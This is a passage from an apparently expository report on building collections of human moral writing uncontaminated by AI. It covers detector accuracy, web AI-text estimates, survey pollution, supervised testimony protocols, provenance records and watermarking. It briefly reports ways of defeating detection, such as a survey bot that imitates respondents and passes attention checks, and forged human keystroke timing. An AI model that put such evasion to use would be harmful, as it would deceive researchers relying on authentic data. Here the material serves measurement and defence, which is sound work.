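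Some of the clues that detectors use are also normal features of sincere moral writing. Desai and colleagues found that models treat an explicitly stated theme or moral as a sign of AI ideas. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas of one TwiceTold story, about a lantern and a firefly, to AI partly because the story ended by stating its lesson, but preachers and grandmothers also end stories this way. IdeaLens similarly tends to give a higher AI score to claims that go beyond their evidence, details that would fit any subject, and advice that mentions no costs. "Be honest with her and it will work out" has all three features, yet people have given each other similar advice for centuries. A detector that rarely errs on peer reviews might therefore err more often on sermons, and it would mainly misclassify the writing of plain, traditional moralists.

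Fable 5.2 judged the prose of the same story to be human because of slips such as "mistook greatness with size." In 2023, detectors treated second-language writing as a sign of AI, but here an unidiomatic phrase was taken as a sign of a human writer. This is only one explanation of one verdict, but it suggests that careful, conventional writers may now have more reason to worry about being wrongly flagged as AI.

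A view that a writer picks up in conversation with a chatbot is likely to leave much less evidence than a complete outline. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to move her father into a nursing home. It suggests she distinguish abandoning him from admitting that she can't lift him anymore. A month later, she writes to a newspaper about the decision. The distinction is the center of her argument, but the rest of the letter is about his two falls, her sister's night shifts and the smell of the first home they visited. An outline of the letter might have a dozen items, with only one from the chatbot.

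In the experiment with increasingly detailed plans, a human theme alone barely changed how IdeaLens classified a document whose details came from a model. This suggests that an AI theme alone would probably not make it flag a letter whose details came from a person, though nobody has tested this directly. The TwiceTold stories provide some indirect evidence. IdeaLens flagged 68 percent of them when given outlines but only 6 percent when given the full text, and the researchers suspect that details the writers added made the difference. The stories it classified as human generally followed their outlines but added new events or details of an imaginary world.

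Asking the woman might not help. She may have forgotten where the distinction came from, and in the experiment on chatbots' influence described earlier, people didn't notice when a chatbot was trying to change their moral judgments. The 98 percent figure is therefore better read as recall for copied plans than for AI influence in general.

### New models can defeat an old detector

A detector's accuracy also depends on which models people are using. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained classifiers on rewrites by some models and tested them on rewrites by others, setting every threshold to flag 1 percent of human abstracts.

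Classifiers trained on the rewrites they had to judge caught nearly all of them. Those trained only on rewrites by a company's earlier models usually did well too, with two exceptions. They caught 26.6 percent of the rewrites by GPT-5, the first model of its generation. They caught 3.8 percent of the rewrites by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, compared with more than 99 percent for the Meta model just before it. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were also the two models whose vocabulary differed most from that of their closest predecessor from the same company.

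A commercial detector had the same difficulty. Pangram 3.3.2, the standard version at the time of the test, flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts. But it labeled 79.8 percent of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites fully human, compared with 6.5 percent of GPT-5's. An editor who looked only at its low false positive rate would have missed the problem. Pangram has since retired that version.

Using a separate classifier for every model catches more AI text but also flags more human writing. Nakajima and Mizuno found that flagging an abstract whenever any of 23 classifiers did caught almost all the AI rewrites, but also flagged 11.9 percent of the human abstracts, because each classifier made different mistakes. One classifier trained on all the models together flagged only 0.8 percent of human abstracts, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Screening a collection of letters from 2023 to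 2026 also requires training on older models, because the collection could contain text from both old and new ones, and classifiers trained on OpenAI's three latest models in the study caught at most 0.2 percent of GPT-4's rewrites.

The percentages could be quite different for op-eds, because the study covers scientific abstracts from one journal and the models were rewriting human findings rather than composing opinions. Idea detection has a milder form of the same weakness. Rajendhran and colleagues report that IdeaLens caught 97 percent of stories by older models in one dataset, but between 51 and 79 percent of stories by four newer models.

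A collector can use an archive of old writing to check whether a detector still works on new models. Whenever a major model comes out, the collector has it rewrite a few hundred advice columns and letters from before 2022 and write new ones on the same dilemmas. The share of originals that the detector flags is an estimate of its false positive rate, and the share of the model's texts that it flags is an estimate of its recall. An easier first check is to compare how often the new model and its predecessors use each word, because in the abstracts study detection usually transferred badly when vocabulary differed greatly.

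### How much AI influence a filter leaves

Suppose a collector gathers 100,000 letters and op-eds from 2025 and 2026. AI wrote 24,000 of them entirely. That share is a guess, somewhat below the 31 percent of recent web text that Desai and colleagues report as flagged in August 2026. People wrote another 10,000 in their own words using ideas from AI, and the remaining 66,000 are human in both wording and ideas. The collector uses a prose detector that flags 97 percent of the AI-written texts and 8 percent of those with only AI ideas, and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the fully human ones.

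The number of AI-influenced texts that get through is

24,000 × 0.03 + 10,000 × 0.92 = 720 + 9,200 = 9,920.

The collector also keeps 66,000 × 0.995 = 65,670 of the human texts. The filtered collection therefore has 75,590 texts, and 13.1 percent of them carry AI influence, down from 34 percent before filtering. Almost all of the remaining influence is in texts that people wrote themselves. Even if the detector caught every text that AI wrote entirely, the share would fall only to 12.3 percent.

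Better detection of ideas helps much more. The table changes only one assumption, the recall for human prose based on AI ideas. The 30 percent recall in the third row is a guess at what a good detector of ideas might achieve if most of the ideas came from conversations rather than outlines.

| Recall for human prose on AI ideas | AI-influenced texts kept | All texts kept | Share with AI influence |
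|---|---|---|---|
| 8%, as Pangram 4 achieved on TwiceTold | 9,920 | 75,590 | 13.1% |
| 68%, as IdeaLens achieved | 3,920 | 69,590 | 5.6% |
| 30%, a guess for views picked up in conversation | 7,720 | 73,390 | 10.5% |
| 98%, as Fable 5.2 achieved | 920 | 66,590 | 1.4% |

A collection with 13 percent AI influence might be acceptable as training material, but it would be a poor baseline for measuring later change. Judging by the third row, even a much better detector might not make the collection a good baseline.

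A popular new model could make the result much worse. If it wrote a third of the 24,000 AI texts and the prose detector missed four in five of those, 6,880 AI texts would get through instead of 720. With 8 percent recall for borrowed ideas, AI would then have influenced about 20 percent of the filtered collection.

False alarms have little effect on these percentages but a large effect on which people the collection represents. If the false positive rate were 5 percent, the top of the range in the recent news test, the collector would lose 3,300 human texts instead of 330, but the share with AI influence in the last row of the table would still be 1.4 percent. If most of those 3,300 texts were sermons and homely advice, the collection would lose a whole style of moral thought without any change in its measured purity. The collector should keep the rejected texts, have people read a random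 sample, and check which kinds of writer the detector rejects most often.

The example also leaves out texts that express human ideas in AI prose. If the collection had another 10,000 of these, Pangram 4 would discard about 5,600 and IdeaLens about 530, at their average rates in the tests. Researchers should discard all of these texts when studying how people phrase their moral views, but could keep the ones the idea detector doesn't flag when counting the views.

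Cost is a smaller obstacle. Desai and colleagues put the price of screening 1,000 documents, averaging about 750 words each, at $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol, $195 with Fable 5.2 and $376 with Pangram 4.1. A collector could first screen all 100,000 texts with Sol for about $2,700, then use Fable to examine the ideas in the roughly 75,000 that remained for about $15,000.

The collector would still need a realistic estimate of recall on borrowed ideas, the most important and least certain number in the calculation. To get one, the collector could recruit 400 people facing similar dilemmas and have a randomly chosen half discuss theirs with a chatbot. A week later, all 400 would write letters about what they decided, by hand and in a supervised room. If the detector flags 31 percent of the letters from the chatbot group and 1 percent of those from the other group, it is picking up the chatbot's influence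 in about 30 percent of cases.

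## Collecting new moral expression where AI writing tools are little used

Since detectors miss many ideas borrowed from AI, a collector may do better to gather new moral expression where people seldom use AI to produce it. To find such places, the collector first needs to know where AI text is common.

### Where AI text is common on the web

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. It estimates that about 24 percent of pages in the last snapshot contained text that AI had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

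| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated share with AI text |
|---|---|
| Most central sites | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |

A site is central if many well-connected sites link to it. The most central group includes the sites of Wikimedia and the European Union, while the least central group includes those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a pizza restaurant, along with many personal sites. This is a problem for collectors because ordinary people are more likely to write about their own lives on a personal site than on a government page.

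The estimates correct for the detectors' mistakes. If a share *p* of pages contains AI text, a detector with recall *R* and false positive rate *F* will flag *pR* + (1 − *p*)*F* of all pages. Rearranging gives

*p* = (share flagged − *F*) / (*R* − *F*).

Suppose a detector with a recall of 72.5 percent and a false positive rate of 4.5 percent flags 27 percent of English pages. The corrected share is 0.225/0.68, or about 33 percent. (The 27 percent is invented, but the error rates are close to those of the team's main detector, Open Pangram, on English text.)

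To estimate false positives, the team ran the detectors on 30 control snapshots from before 2022 and treated nearly every flag as a mistake. To check this, they ran the stronger Pangram 4 on 20,100 of these old pages. It flagged two, neither of them among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. The false positive rate ranged from 4.5 percent on English-only pages to 28.5 percent on bilingual ones, so the team estimated it separately for different kinds of page. They took their recall estimates from test collections of known AI text, and their full statistical model lets both error rates shift after 2021.

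The figure for pages without English is the least certain. Open Pangram caught only 36.3 percent of the AI texts in the non-English test collection, all generated by models from about 2023, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages that none of the tests covered. If its true recall on these pages were half as high, the estimate would roughly double to 34 percent, about the same as for English. The second detector, Binoculars, scored only English and bilingual pages, and did hardly better than chance on them. Russell and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their newspaper audit, with AI text in 31.0 percent of articles in other languages and 8.0 percent of those in English, so a collector can't assume that Spanish or Polish writing contains less AI text.

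Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) similarly analyzed 490,000 English pages with Open Pangram, but without the correction, and found signs of AI in about 10 percent of pages from July 2026. Dividing that by a recall of 72.5 percent gives only 14 percent, so missed texts can't explain the whole gap between the two studies. The studies agree on the pattern, but the overall level is less certain. The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026) reports that Pew also found far more AI text on .com sites than on .edu and .gov sites. More than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI, a more relevant figure for anyone collecting new writing.

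Neither study covers pages behind logins, and Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. Their results don't show how much AI text is in private messages or individual forum comments, and they don't cover speech.

### Settings where people use AI less

A person uses AI directly when a tool supplies words or arguments for what they say or write. Someone who speaks or writes unaided may still have been exposed to AI indirectly, through past conversations with chatbots or through people and pages that chatbots influenced. The settings below limit direct use to different degrees, but none rules out indirect exposure.

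| Setting | Moral content | How AI can still enter | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised handwriting | A considered verdict with reasons | The writer consulted a chatbot beforehand or memorized a draft | People who write with difficulty or can't attend |
| Recorded conversation | Reasons given under questioning, doubts, changes of mind | Remembered advice, or a phone within reach | People who won't speak freely on a recording |
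| Oral history | Past choices and how they turned out | AI-written questions or an edited transcript | The young, and people nobody thinks to interview |
| Citizens' assemblies | Strangers weighing a public question together | Briefing papers, reading at home, AI summaries of the discussion | People who can't spare several weekends |
| Court testimony | Excuses and blame, tested by cross-examination | Statements that lawyers drafted with AI, or rehearsed answers | Anyone whose dispute never reaches a hearing |
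| Parliamentary debate | Opposing arguments, with a date and often a vote | AI-drafted speeches and briefings | Almost everyone except politicians |
| Worship | Religious teaching applied to daily life | AI-drafted sermons and prayers | Nonbelievers, and worshippers who only listen |
| Communities with little access to chatbots | Local customs and disputes that rarely appear online | Radio, visiting relatives, translation software | Most of the population |

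Formal texts are not necessarily free of AI writing. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on British and Swedish parliamentary texts from before 2022 and on AI texts based on summaries of them. The classifier flagged 6.5 percent of Swedish motions from the 2025–26 session as AI-generated, up from 0.03 percent in 2021–22. It also flagged 2.1 percent of British written statements from the first four months of 2026, up from 0.13 percent in 2021.

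In 2026, 15.5 percent of British statements had at least one flagged paragraph. The same method flagged 2.4 percent of statements from 2021, presumably by mistake, so the real increase is probably closer to 13 percentage points. The researchers found no text in either country that disclosed using AI.

The study covers written texts, but a member can also read an AI-drafted speech aloud, and the official transcript won't show where it came from. Interruptions and answers to unexpected questions are safer material than prepared speeches. The same is true in court, where a witness may have had help with a written statement but has to answer the other side's lawyer alone.

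Recordings of worship contain little conversation. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) collected podcasts on several subjects and kept only episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking. Only 16.2 percent of the religious episodes met this criterion, compared with 40.8 percent of those on science and technology and roughly 60 to 75 percent in the other categories. Because a sermon contains only the preacher's views, a collector who wants the congregation's should record a discussion group after the service, with everyone's consent.

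Speech is also quicker to collect than writing. The TwiceTold writers spent one to two hours on each 500-word story, though they had to follow an outline. At that pace, 400 supervised letters would take 400 to 800 hours to write. Most people can say 500 words in about four minutes, although spoken answers contain repetition and false starts.

Communities with little access to chatbots differ from others in many ways besides their exposure to AI. People in a remote fishing village may be older, poorer and more religious than people in the nearest city, so their judgments don't show what city dwellers would think without chatbots. They also can't describe what it is like to lose an AI companion or to hear a chatbot speak as their dead mother. People who can describe these things have been indirectly exposed to AI influence through the same experience that makes their testimony valuable.

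### Online surveys and crowd work

Paying people to answer questions online costs much less than any of this, but they may use a chatbot to write their answers. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarize research abstracts. From keystroke records and a classifier, they estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers used a language model. Chatbots summarize well, so the rate could be lower for questions about workers' own opinions.

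For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) asked 250 Americans for their opinions about privacy and drones in the summer of 2025, recording keystrokes, pasted text and switches between browser tabs. They suspected AI use in fewer than 10 percent of responses from Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants, but in more than 80 percent of those from Mechanical Turk, though they could not confirm individual cases. When they asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, none appeared to, but use there was already so low that this is weak evidence that the request worked. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made the answers worse.

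Some programs can now complete a whole survey. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that adopts an age, income and level of education, remembers its earlier answers, and types one key at a time with plausible typos. It passed 99.8 percent of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials. One question asked humans to type 17 and AI models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time.

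Such programs still seem rare in practice. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but around 16 percent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detection tool, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the tool. The study's lead author thinks that even the flagged responses mostly came from older, cruder bots.

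Some of this dispute comes from treating different problems as one. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish people who get help with their answers, programs that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and programs that maintain accounts on a survey platform without human involvement. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second, and that the third would be much harder to do undetected. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. For moral data, the first problem alone is serious, because a real person with a long and honest account history can still paste in a chatbot's opinion.

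*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) warns that today's low rates of AI use are a poor guide to future risk, because freely downloadable models and software lower the cost of automating survey responses. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that existing detectors easily caught simple uses of AI but did little better than chance on programs that imitated a whole respondent. Combining several behavioral clues improved detection, but instructions to the program could defeat individual clues.

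AI answers can also remove the disagreement a collector wants to record. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* compares AI-generated answers with human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT. The AI answers were more alike and more positive, particularly when they described social groups. A survey about duties to refugees could therefore lose many of its hostile or ambivalent replies. Some AI answers have probably entered research data already. In the survey behind *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era* (2026), 44 researchers had noticed AI answers in text they had paid for, and about six of them included those answers without any special treatment.

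### Chatbot vocabulary in unscripted speech

Supervision doesn't remove what people have already picked up from chatbots. The best evidence is the podcast study by Yakura and colleagues, extended in 2026, which covers 824,634 episodes that a classifier judged to be unscripted. For each word that ChatGPT favors, the researchers estimated how often people would have used it without ChatGPT. They used a synthetic control, a combination of other words whose frequency had followed a similar path before the chatbot's release.

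Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was about 44 percent above this estimate. The share was 32 percent above it in education and 31 percent in business, but only 9 percent in a sample of all subjects, and slightly below it in sports. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common. When the researchers repeated the analysis with false release dates from before ChatGPT, they found no such rise.

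Many speakers later dropped "delve." By early 2026, its use was 15 percent below the estimate in science podcasts and 35 percent below in the general sample. The decline began around the time people started to recognize the word as a sign of AI and newer models stopped using it so often. Some people now avoid the word because of chatbots, so a collector can't treat its absence as evidence that a speaker has had little exposure to them. Other words, such as "meticulous" and "boast," have remained more common.

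Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each pair of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup," the researchers randomly chose which word the chatbot would use. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment lasted one session, so it can't show how long the effect lasts.

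People also copy words from each other. Blevins (2026, *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*) studied real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages and found that users adapted their style to the chatbot about as much as people adapt to another person. But a chatbot reaches far more people than any one person does. In a simulated social network, Yakura and colleagues found that a word favored by one highly connected source also reached people who had no direct contact with that source. This is a reason to expect some indirect exposure even among people who never use chatbots.

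Other studies support a smaller or less certain effect. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found more AI-style words in conference talks, but the speakers may have been reading from AI-assisted scripts. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) examined 22.1 million words from unscripted podcasts and found that the use of 20 such words rose moderately overall, with no clear change in their synonyms. Six of the 20 became less common, and the researchers leave open what caused the changes.

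The pattern extends beyond English. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that words associated with AI became more common in news writing in 26 languages and less common in eight, though journalists may have used AI to write some of the articles. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) cautions that people can adopt such words without their language as a whole becoming more uniform. To show that it has become more uniform, researchers would need evidence that people are using fewer of the alternatives to those words.

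Vocabulary is only weak evidence about moral judgment. A man who has started to say "meticulous" may think the same as before about his duties to his brother. A person's judgments can also change while their vocabulary stays the same, as with the letter about the nursing home. To look for borrowed ideas, a collector has to compare the judgments.

### A protocol for new moral testimony

Suppose a collector wants 240 people to judge a dilemma about a woman who has stopped speaking to her father because he belittles her. One workable procedure is this:

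1. **Recruit people offline.** The collector writes to randomly chosen addresses and visits libraries, clinics, workplaces and congregations, aiming for a mix of ages and levels of schooling among both frequent users and nonusers of chatbots. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center, and 24 percent use them daily, so neither group should be hard to find.
2. **Record earlier AI use.** At least a week before the session, participants complete a questionnaire about chatbots, television, radio, newspapers and religious services. The range of topics makes the purpose harder to guess. It asks how often they use chatbots, whether they seek personal advice from them, and whether the people they live or work with do.
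3. **Supervise the session.** Participants leave phones, smart watches and smart glasses outside. An interviewer reads the dilemma aloud from a fixed script and asks follow-up questions that people wrote.
4. **Ask for a judgment before any discussion.** Each person gives a verdict and reasons alone, aloud or in handwriting. Groups of eight then discuss the dilemma, and everyone gives a second verdict in private.
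5. **Ask about this particular problem last.** The interviewer asks whether the participant has faced something similar, and whom or what they consulted. Asking earlier could lead people to change their answers.
6. **Keep the original recording.** The collector stores the audio and handwritten pages with the transcripts, which can also help to show later how the text came about.

The order of the fourth step matters because discussion can make judgments within a group more correlated. If it raises the average correlation within each group to 0.3, then by the earlier formula a group of eight counts as 8/3.1, or about 2.6 independent judgments, and all 30 groups count as about 77 instead of 240. The discussion is still worth recording because people often give their best reasons when someone disagrees with them.

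The recording matters because a change in transcription software can look like a change in how people speak. Yakura and colleagues noticed that "um" suddenly became more common in YouTube's transcripts around May 2020, probably because YouTube had changed its transcription software. They avoided the problem in their podcast study by transcribing every episode with the same program. A collector who keeps the audio can do this years later, and can also check whether software has made a hesitant answer look confident.

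In-person work also distorts answers. Some people will give an interviewer the answer they think is respectable, especially about family. In an in-person pilot with 88 students, Xu and Malkin found that the students didn't do some things that are common online, such as browsing other websites during the survey. This helps keep AI out, but it also means that people may behave differently in a supervised room than at home.

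### Why a difference between groups may not come from AI

After the sessions, the collector can compare people with high and low exposure to chatbots. Suppose 62.5 percent of 200 frequent users think the woman is right to stop speaking to her father, compared with 47.5 percent of 200 nonusers. This difference would not by itself show that chatbots have made people more accepting of family estrangement.

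But the groups may also differ in age. Here is one way to get exactly those figures without any effect of AI:

| | Frequent users | Nonusers | Share who side with the woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 150 | 50 | 70% in both groups |
| 40 and over | 50 | 150 | 40% in both groups |
| Total who side with her | 125 of 200 (62.5%) | 95 of 200 (47.5%) | |

Within each age group, users and nonusers agree equally often. The 15-point difference arises only because more of the users are young. These figures are invented, but chatbot use does vary with age. Jungco (2026) reports in *Over Half of US Teens Use AI for Schoolwork, Pew Data Shows* that nearly two-thirds of American teenagers have used chatbots, compared with about half of adults.

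Differences in schooling can mislead a collector in a similar way. If people with degrees use chatbots more at work and are also more used to qualifying their opinions, frequent users will say "it depends" more often. The collector might attribute this to chatbots' balanced tone, although the same people would have answered that way in 2019.

The remedy is to compare people of similar age, schooling, religion and family circumstances, but this works only for differences that the collector has measured. People who ask chatbots for personal advice may always have been more willing to reconsider a family duty, and a questionnaire about their present habits cannot fully show what they were like before. The comparison also needs roughly 1,570 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points when opinion divides about evenly. A project with 240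 participants can collect valuable testimony, but it will probably miss a difference of that size.

Random assignment would separate the effect of chatbots from these other differences. The collector could offer a randomly chosen half of the nonusers several months of access to a chatbot, then ask both halves to judge the same new dilemmas. But those who accepted would no longer have low exposure, so the collector should record everyone's judgments on the main questions before the experiment begins.

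## Certifying that new writing is human

A collector who has watched 240 people give their judgments knows how they did it, but someone who downloads the collection in 2035 needs a provenance record, which is evidence kept with a text about who wrote it, when and how. Such a record can support several claims, and a certificate that only calls a text "human" doesn't show which of them anyone checked.

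| Claim | Main evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| The text existed by a certain date | A trusted timestamp | The collector obtained it too late |
| A known person submitted it | An identity check and a digital signature | Somebody lends or sells an identity |
| A person typed it | A log of keystrokes | Software imitates human typing |
| A person chose its words | Supervised writing, a revision history, a declaration | The writer copies AI text out by hand, or lies |
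| The ideas are the writer's own | A declaration, questions to the writer | The writer hides or has forgotten a conversation with a chatbot |

No technical method directly proves the last claim, which matters most for evidence of independent judgment.

### Proving when a text existed

To prove a date, the collector runs the file through a hash function, a public formula that turns a text of any length into a short string. The common function SHA-256 produces 64 characters, and changing one comma in the text gives a completely different result. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same hash. The collector sends the hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the time, signs both with a secret key and returns the signed record. Years later, anyone with the text can hash it again, compare the results and check the signature. The authority never sees the text, so personal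 writing can stay private.

One timestamp can cover a whole collection. The collector hashes 1,000 essays, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains to be timestamped. That takes ten rounds, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. To prove the date of one essay, the collector shows that essay and ten hashes, and can keep the other 999 essays private.

A timestamp proves only that a text existed by a certain date. If a library timestamps a file of forum threads in December 2026, that doesn't prove the threads date from 2021, because a chatbot could have written them in 2024 with false dates. The library would need other evidence for the earlier date, such as an independent archive's copy. It should still timestamp the file immediately, because the timestamp exposes any later change, and until the file has one, somebody could alter it unnoticed. The signature methods used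 in timestamps also become easier to break as computers improve, so the library should timestamp its old records again before the original methods can be broken.

Showing that a text was written after a certain date requires a different method. On the morning of a supervised session, the collector could choose one detail of the dilemma at random, such as whether the estranged father is 58 or 81. Anyone whose argument depends on the father's age must have written that part after the draw, and a timestamp that evening shows that the text existed by then. The random detail also makes a memorized chatbot draft less useful.

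### Signed provenance records

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organizations, has a standard for recording a file's history. A program that creates or edits a file writes a record of what it did, called a manifest, adds a hash of the content, and signs both together. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the signature makes tampering evident, and a trust model helps users decide whether to believe the signer. The manifest can include a timestamp, and C2PA guidance lets a later program add one as "proof of existence" if the original program was offline.

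A digital signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement is true. If a writing program records that a user typed an essay, a reader has to trust that program, and the program can't detect whether the user was copying a chatbot's text from a phone.

Text poses a further difficulty because a plain text file has no separate place for a manifest. PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* lists three methods in version 2.4 of the C2PA standard. Two are for web pages and structured files. The third hides the manifest in the text itself, using invisible characters that survive copying and pasting. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every letter and symbol, has 256 of these characters, called "variation selectors", for choosing between forms of a character. A byte also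 has 256 possible values, so each byte of the manifest becomes one invisible character. A 3,000-byte manifest would add 3,000 characters to a letter that might have only 2,500 visible ones.

In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a note for Unicode's technical committee, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that this breaks Unicode's rules for those characters, though they think it is unlikely to disrupt searching or display. For a collector, the greater weakness is that the manifest is lost whenever a program removes unusual characters or someone retypes the letter. A collector should keep the manifest in a separate repository, which the C2PA standard allows, and treat a missing manifest as no evidence either way.

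### Authors' declarations and identity checks

The best-known mark for human writing is "Human Authored," which the Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, introduced in January 2025. According to the Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, an author signs an agreement that the book contains no more than a trivial amount of AI-generated text, and receives a registration number and a logo. Authors may use AI to correct spelling but not to rewrite full sentences. Nonmembers pay $10 a title and prove their identity through an outside service. The Guild's *Human Authored Certification* page links to a public database where readers can look up a book.

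Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* reports that more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles by March 2026, when the Guild opened the program to nonmembers. Britain's Society of Authors launched its own version that month. Dillon (2026), in *Human Authored*, counts over 1,400 authors and more than 2,000 books six months later. The Writers' Union of Canada followed in late November. These numbers are small for publishing. The American program also covers only books so far, so it can't certify a moral essay or a letter to an editor.

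The Guild doesn't examine manuscripts, because it knows of no "truly reliable way" to test for AI material. The best detectors now catch nearly every book written entirely by AI, so the Guild is too pessimistic about those, but its doubt is still fair for ideas that a writer borrowed from AI. Instead of testing, the Guild relies on the threat of legal action, and compares its agreement with the promises authors make in any publishing contract. This threat is a reasonable deterrent for a novelist with a reputation and royalties to lose, but it would deter few people who sell one essay to a research project for $30, since nobody is likely to sue them.

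In *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (The Book (and Bird) Room, 2026), an organizer of the Canadian program complains that critics focus on absolute proof and that people run other writers' work through detectors to embarrass them. A declaration has some value without proof, because many people who would quietly use a chatbot won't sign a false statement about it. Books By People, a British certifier, asks for more than a declaration. It interviews publishers, then examines each book's manuscript history and copyright agreements and runs what it calls a signature analysis, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Lanserer merkeordning for KI-fri litteratur*.

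The Guild's declaration leaves an important gap for moral writing because its definition covers only the text. The declaration permits brainstorming with AI "only at a very high level," and says that using AI to develop characters or plot violates the spirit of the mark. Even so, the woman in the earlier example, who took her central distinction about the nursing home from a chatbot but wrote every sentence herself, could probably sign in good faith. A collector should therefore ask separately whether AI supplied any sentences, whether it translated or corrected any, and whether the writer discussed the dilemma with a chatbot beforehand.

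An identity check links a text to a named person. Proof of personhood is more private, showing only that an account holder is a human with no other account in the same system. An issuer checks this once, for instance with a passport or, at the company World, an iris scan. The holder can then show each website a different code, so that a site can recognize a repeat visitor but two sites can't link their records of the same person. This would stop one person from submitting 300 essays under 300 names and having them counted as 300 separate judgments. But like a survey account opened honestly, it is no evidence of who wrote an answer, and some people will rent out their credentials.

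### Logs of typing and revision

A keystroke log records the time of each keystroke, including deletions. People composing text tend to pause, type in bursts and go back to revise, while people copying it type in long, steady runs. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) gives a revision ratio of 0.23 for composing and 0.02 for copying. According to *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026), Crossley and colleagues used such patterns in 2024 to tell original essays from copied ones with 99 percent accuracy.

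In *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, Condrey (2026) proposes a measure that also uses the content. A program scores the difficulty of each word or word fragment, for instance by how surprising it is in context, and measures the pause before it. It then calculates the rank correlation between difficulty and pause length. This is typically between 0.35 and 0.55 for people composing, who have to think before the hard parts, and below 0.15 for people copying, whose speed depends mostly on finger movement.

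In a test based on essays by 4,971 writers, a classifier that used seven features of the typing ranked a random genuine session above a random fake one 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The fakes were pasted text and three grades of forged timing, so the figure doesn't measure how well the method catches someone copying by hand. Condrey works for a company, Writerslogic, so independent tests would be stronger evidence.

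An earlier paper by the same author, *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (Condrey, 2026), showed that simpler logs prove little. It studied detectors that use only timing, such as how much the gaps between keystrokes vary. The detectors easily separated human typing from crude automated input. But all 34 people who typed out AI-written essays passed, because the typing itself was human. Software that imitates human timing passed at least 99.8 percent of the time. Even with a threshold strict enough to reject 16.3 percent of honest sessions, 59 percent of the best forgeries passed.

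Crossley's 99 percent is compatible with these failures because his copyists were not trying to hide anything and his method also examined bursts and revisions. A determined cheat could pause and make false starts on purpose, or type a chatbot's argument while composing the transitions. A log is therefore good evidence that a person typed a text and moderate evidence that the person composed it. It is almost no evidence of where the ideas came from, since it would not record a conversation with a chatbot the week before.

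Supervised writing, as in the sessions described in the previous section, is still stronger evidence that a person chose the words, because the writer has no second screen from which to copy a chatbot's text. It costs more, and it also can't show that the ideas are free of AI influence.

### Watermarks in AI text

A developer can also mark its own model's output so that others can recognize it. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Sumanth Dathathri et al., 2024) describes Google DeepMind's SynthID, which puts the mark in the choice of words. In a simplified version, the model draws two candidates for the next token from its usual probabilities. A secret key, combined with the last few tokens, gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1 that looks random to anyone without the key. The program keeps the candidate with the higher score.

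Human text has an average score of about 0.5, because its writers don't know the key. The better of two coin tosses is a 1 three quarters of the time, so if the two candidates differ at a share *h* of positions, watermarked text averages

1/2 + *h*/4.

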